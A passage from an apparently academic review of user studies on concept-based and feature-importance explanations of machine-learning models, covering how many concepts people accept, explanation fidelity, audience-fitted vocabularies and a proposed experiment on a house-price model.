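This is stronger evidence against new names than against familiar ones. The participants had to look up what each name meant, and every question required them to use all the concepts. Someone who reads that a house is expensive because of its "basement" already knows the word and need not read further. Lage and colleagues cite earlier work in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes helped people predict a logic program's output faster. A group like "SOCIAL", which combines crime, school staffing and residents' status in the Boston example, is more like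 the names in the alien experiment, because readers cannot guess what it includes.

### How many concepts people accept

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, asked 125 people to predict how a network would classify photographs of places. Each explanation was a weighted sum of visual concepts, such as +4.2 for a bed and −1.3 for a sofa when the class is "bedroom". Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, and the program added up the scores for four possible classes. Participants then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each class instead.

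| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the concept groups, the table's predictions are the classes that scored highest given the concepts people ticked. The photographs were chosen so that correct ticks would always lead to the network's prediction, so all the errors came from people missing concepts or seeing ones that were not there.

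Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offer little or no advantage over examples, but their study was too small to rule out a useful advantage. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 31 people, and the true difference between 8 concepts and examples could be anywhere from about −9 to +18 percentage points.

Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing that the longer ones matched more of the network's predictions. The most popular choice was 16 (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 32. That seems high, since people took more than two and a half times as long with 32 concepts as with 8, and their predictions did not improve.

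Främling's nine concepts for the Ames houses are well within this limit, and the model's 80 features are far above it. But a list of the nine most important single features would be just as short. The study supports short explanations, and grouping is only one way to shorten them. The times also do not apply to tables, because someone reading a chart of house concepts does not have to find each one in a picture.

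### Predicting a model and finding its faults

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues generated artificial pictures to control which attributes a network relied on, then asked 240 people to identify those attributes. People who only compared pictures with the network's predictions did better than people who received concept-based explanations. People who received counterfactual explanations, which show how a picture would have to change to get a different prediction, did about as well as those who only compared pictures, and identified some attributes more accurately.

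The concepts in that study came from inside a network, so the result does not apply directly to named groups of inputs. But it does show that a test of intermediate concepts should include a group that sees only examples and predictions, because a method can beat LIME and still be less useful than no explanation method.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, 2026) reports more favourable results from two studies with 705 participants. In both, people chose between two classes and could inspect the model's concepts, change them and see how its prediction responded. With this help, they could make more accurate decisions than people working alone or with an AI system that gave no explanation, but only when they found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and actively used the controls. Bogani also discusses how wrongly detected concepts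 may undermine trust.

If the same holds for groups of input features, a static chart of nine concepts may help readers less than a program that lets them change the basement features and see how the predicted price changes. Such a program is easy to build for a model with tabular inputs, but its effect on readers is untested.

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. *ConSim* (2025) gives a language model a concept-based explanation and measures how well it then predicts the explained model's outputs. It claims to be the first work to test concept-based explanations this way, although Ramaswamy and colleagues had already asked people to make similar predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) replicated the approach and found that language models can predict the outputs without using the explanation. For example, a language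 model can often guess how a classifier will label a film review just by reading the review. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the explanation helped, and even weaker evidence that a person would understand it.

### Fitting the words to the listener

Adapting a vocabulary can be justified even if concepts are not better for everyone. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, treat explainability as relative to an audience, a context and a purpose. Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, extend this by treating explanation as an interaction rather than a transfer of information. On this view, an explanation that matches the model perfectly can still be poor if it does not fit what the person is trying to do. A buyer who wants to negotiate needs to know which faults the seller could repair, while a valuer who checks the model may need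 every rating separately.

Some evidence suggests that laypeople and doctors respond differently to explanations. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) adds text from a language model to SHAP charts and compares how clear people find the results. Laypeople gave the charts alone an average of 1.55, charts with generic text 2.64, and charts with text fitted to the context 3.28. Doctors rated them 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2, and preferred concise explanations. The fitted text added 1.73 points for laypeople and 0.95 for doctors, though clarity ratings don't test understanding.

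*Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) measured both satisfaction and understanding. Eighty people with no expertise in AI or insurance advised a fictional customer about the price of her car insurance and answered 22 questions about the explanation. The basic version showed each feature's SHAP value on a card. The study tested two additions to it. The first was background information, including an actuary's account of why each feature matters. The second was a set of tools for exploring the explanation, with examples of other prices and buttons for sorting the cards, including by category.

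| Version | Average correct answers (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Basic cards | 14.37 |
| With background information | 15.90 |
| With tools for exploring | 14.32 |
| With both | 15.05 |

Both additions made people more satisfied. The background information came close to a significant improvement in understanding, but the tools did not improve it. Sorting cards by category comes closest to a vocabulary of groups, though the categories had no scores of their own and sorting was only one of several tools.

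Another approach changes the model itself to suit the reader, by training it on features that people already understand. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, developed a questionnaire that measures how well people understand a feature in a table. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) used such scores to select features that were understandable and informative, and trained random forests on them. In direct comparisons, people preferred the resulting explanations more often than chance.

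### When familiar words mislead

People can like inaccurate explanations, so preference and satisfaction can be harmful goals. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a classifier for bail decisions that openly used race and gender, then produced a second set of rules to explain it. These rules left out race and gender and relied on features that experts expect, such as earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier if they saw this explanation instead of the classifier's own rules.

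The misleading rules can still reproduce the classifier's decisions, because other features often reveal a person's race or gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead even when it matches every decision, so checking how often an explanation agrees with the model cannot rule this out.

Contextual importance is harder to manipulate this way, because the score of any group that contains race includes race's effect on the output. But an analyst can leave race out of the vocabulary, as Främling's Ames concepts leave out the neighbourhood. An analyst can also group race with education and housing under the name "personal circumstances". That group's score would be correct, and a reader would probably see nothing wrong with it.

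The bail experiment shows that experts do trust explanations that don't match the model's behaviour. Främling and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody can trust such an explanation, however convincing it appears, which is sound advice but does not describe how these experts behaved. Lakkaraju and Bastani misled people by favouring features those people considered relevant and removing ones they considered problematic. An honest analyst who fits the vocabulary of an explanation to the listener's expectations could do much the same by accident. Listing the members of every group and keeping sensitive features out of larger groups would make this less likely.

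### The missing experiment

A direct test could use the Ames model and show everyone the same predictions, with the same method of scoring. Chance would decide which explanation each person sees:

- example houses with their predicted prices, and no scores
- the nine most important single features
- nine named concepts, with their members listed
- the same nine groups with their members listed but no names
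- nine random groups of the same sizes, with their members listed.

Comparing named and unnamed groups would isolate the effect of the names, and comparing unnamed groups with random groups would show whether the choice of groups matters. Comparing groups with single features would settle which list to show in practice.

Participants would predict how the model's price changes when a house has, for example, a new garage or a worse basement. They would then examine a second model with a planted fault, such as relying too much on the neighbourhood, and decide whether to use it. Some participants would see a concept with the wrong name. If familiar names help, people should predict better and reject the faulty model more often. If the names only reassure people, they will trust both models more.

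The experiment could test whether vocabularies should fit the listener by including estate agents and first-time buyers and giving half of each group the vocabulary designed for the other group. Each group should do better with its own vocabulary. Rossberg and colleagues' questionnaire could show beforehand which features the buyers do not understand.

The study would have to be much larger than most of those above. If people's scores vary as much as in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, it would take about 100 people per explanation to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, and about 400 to detect a difference of 5 points. With 20 people per method, as in the capsule study, the difference would have to be about 22 points to have the same chance of being detected.
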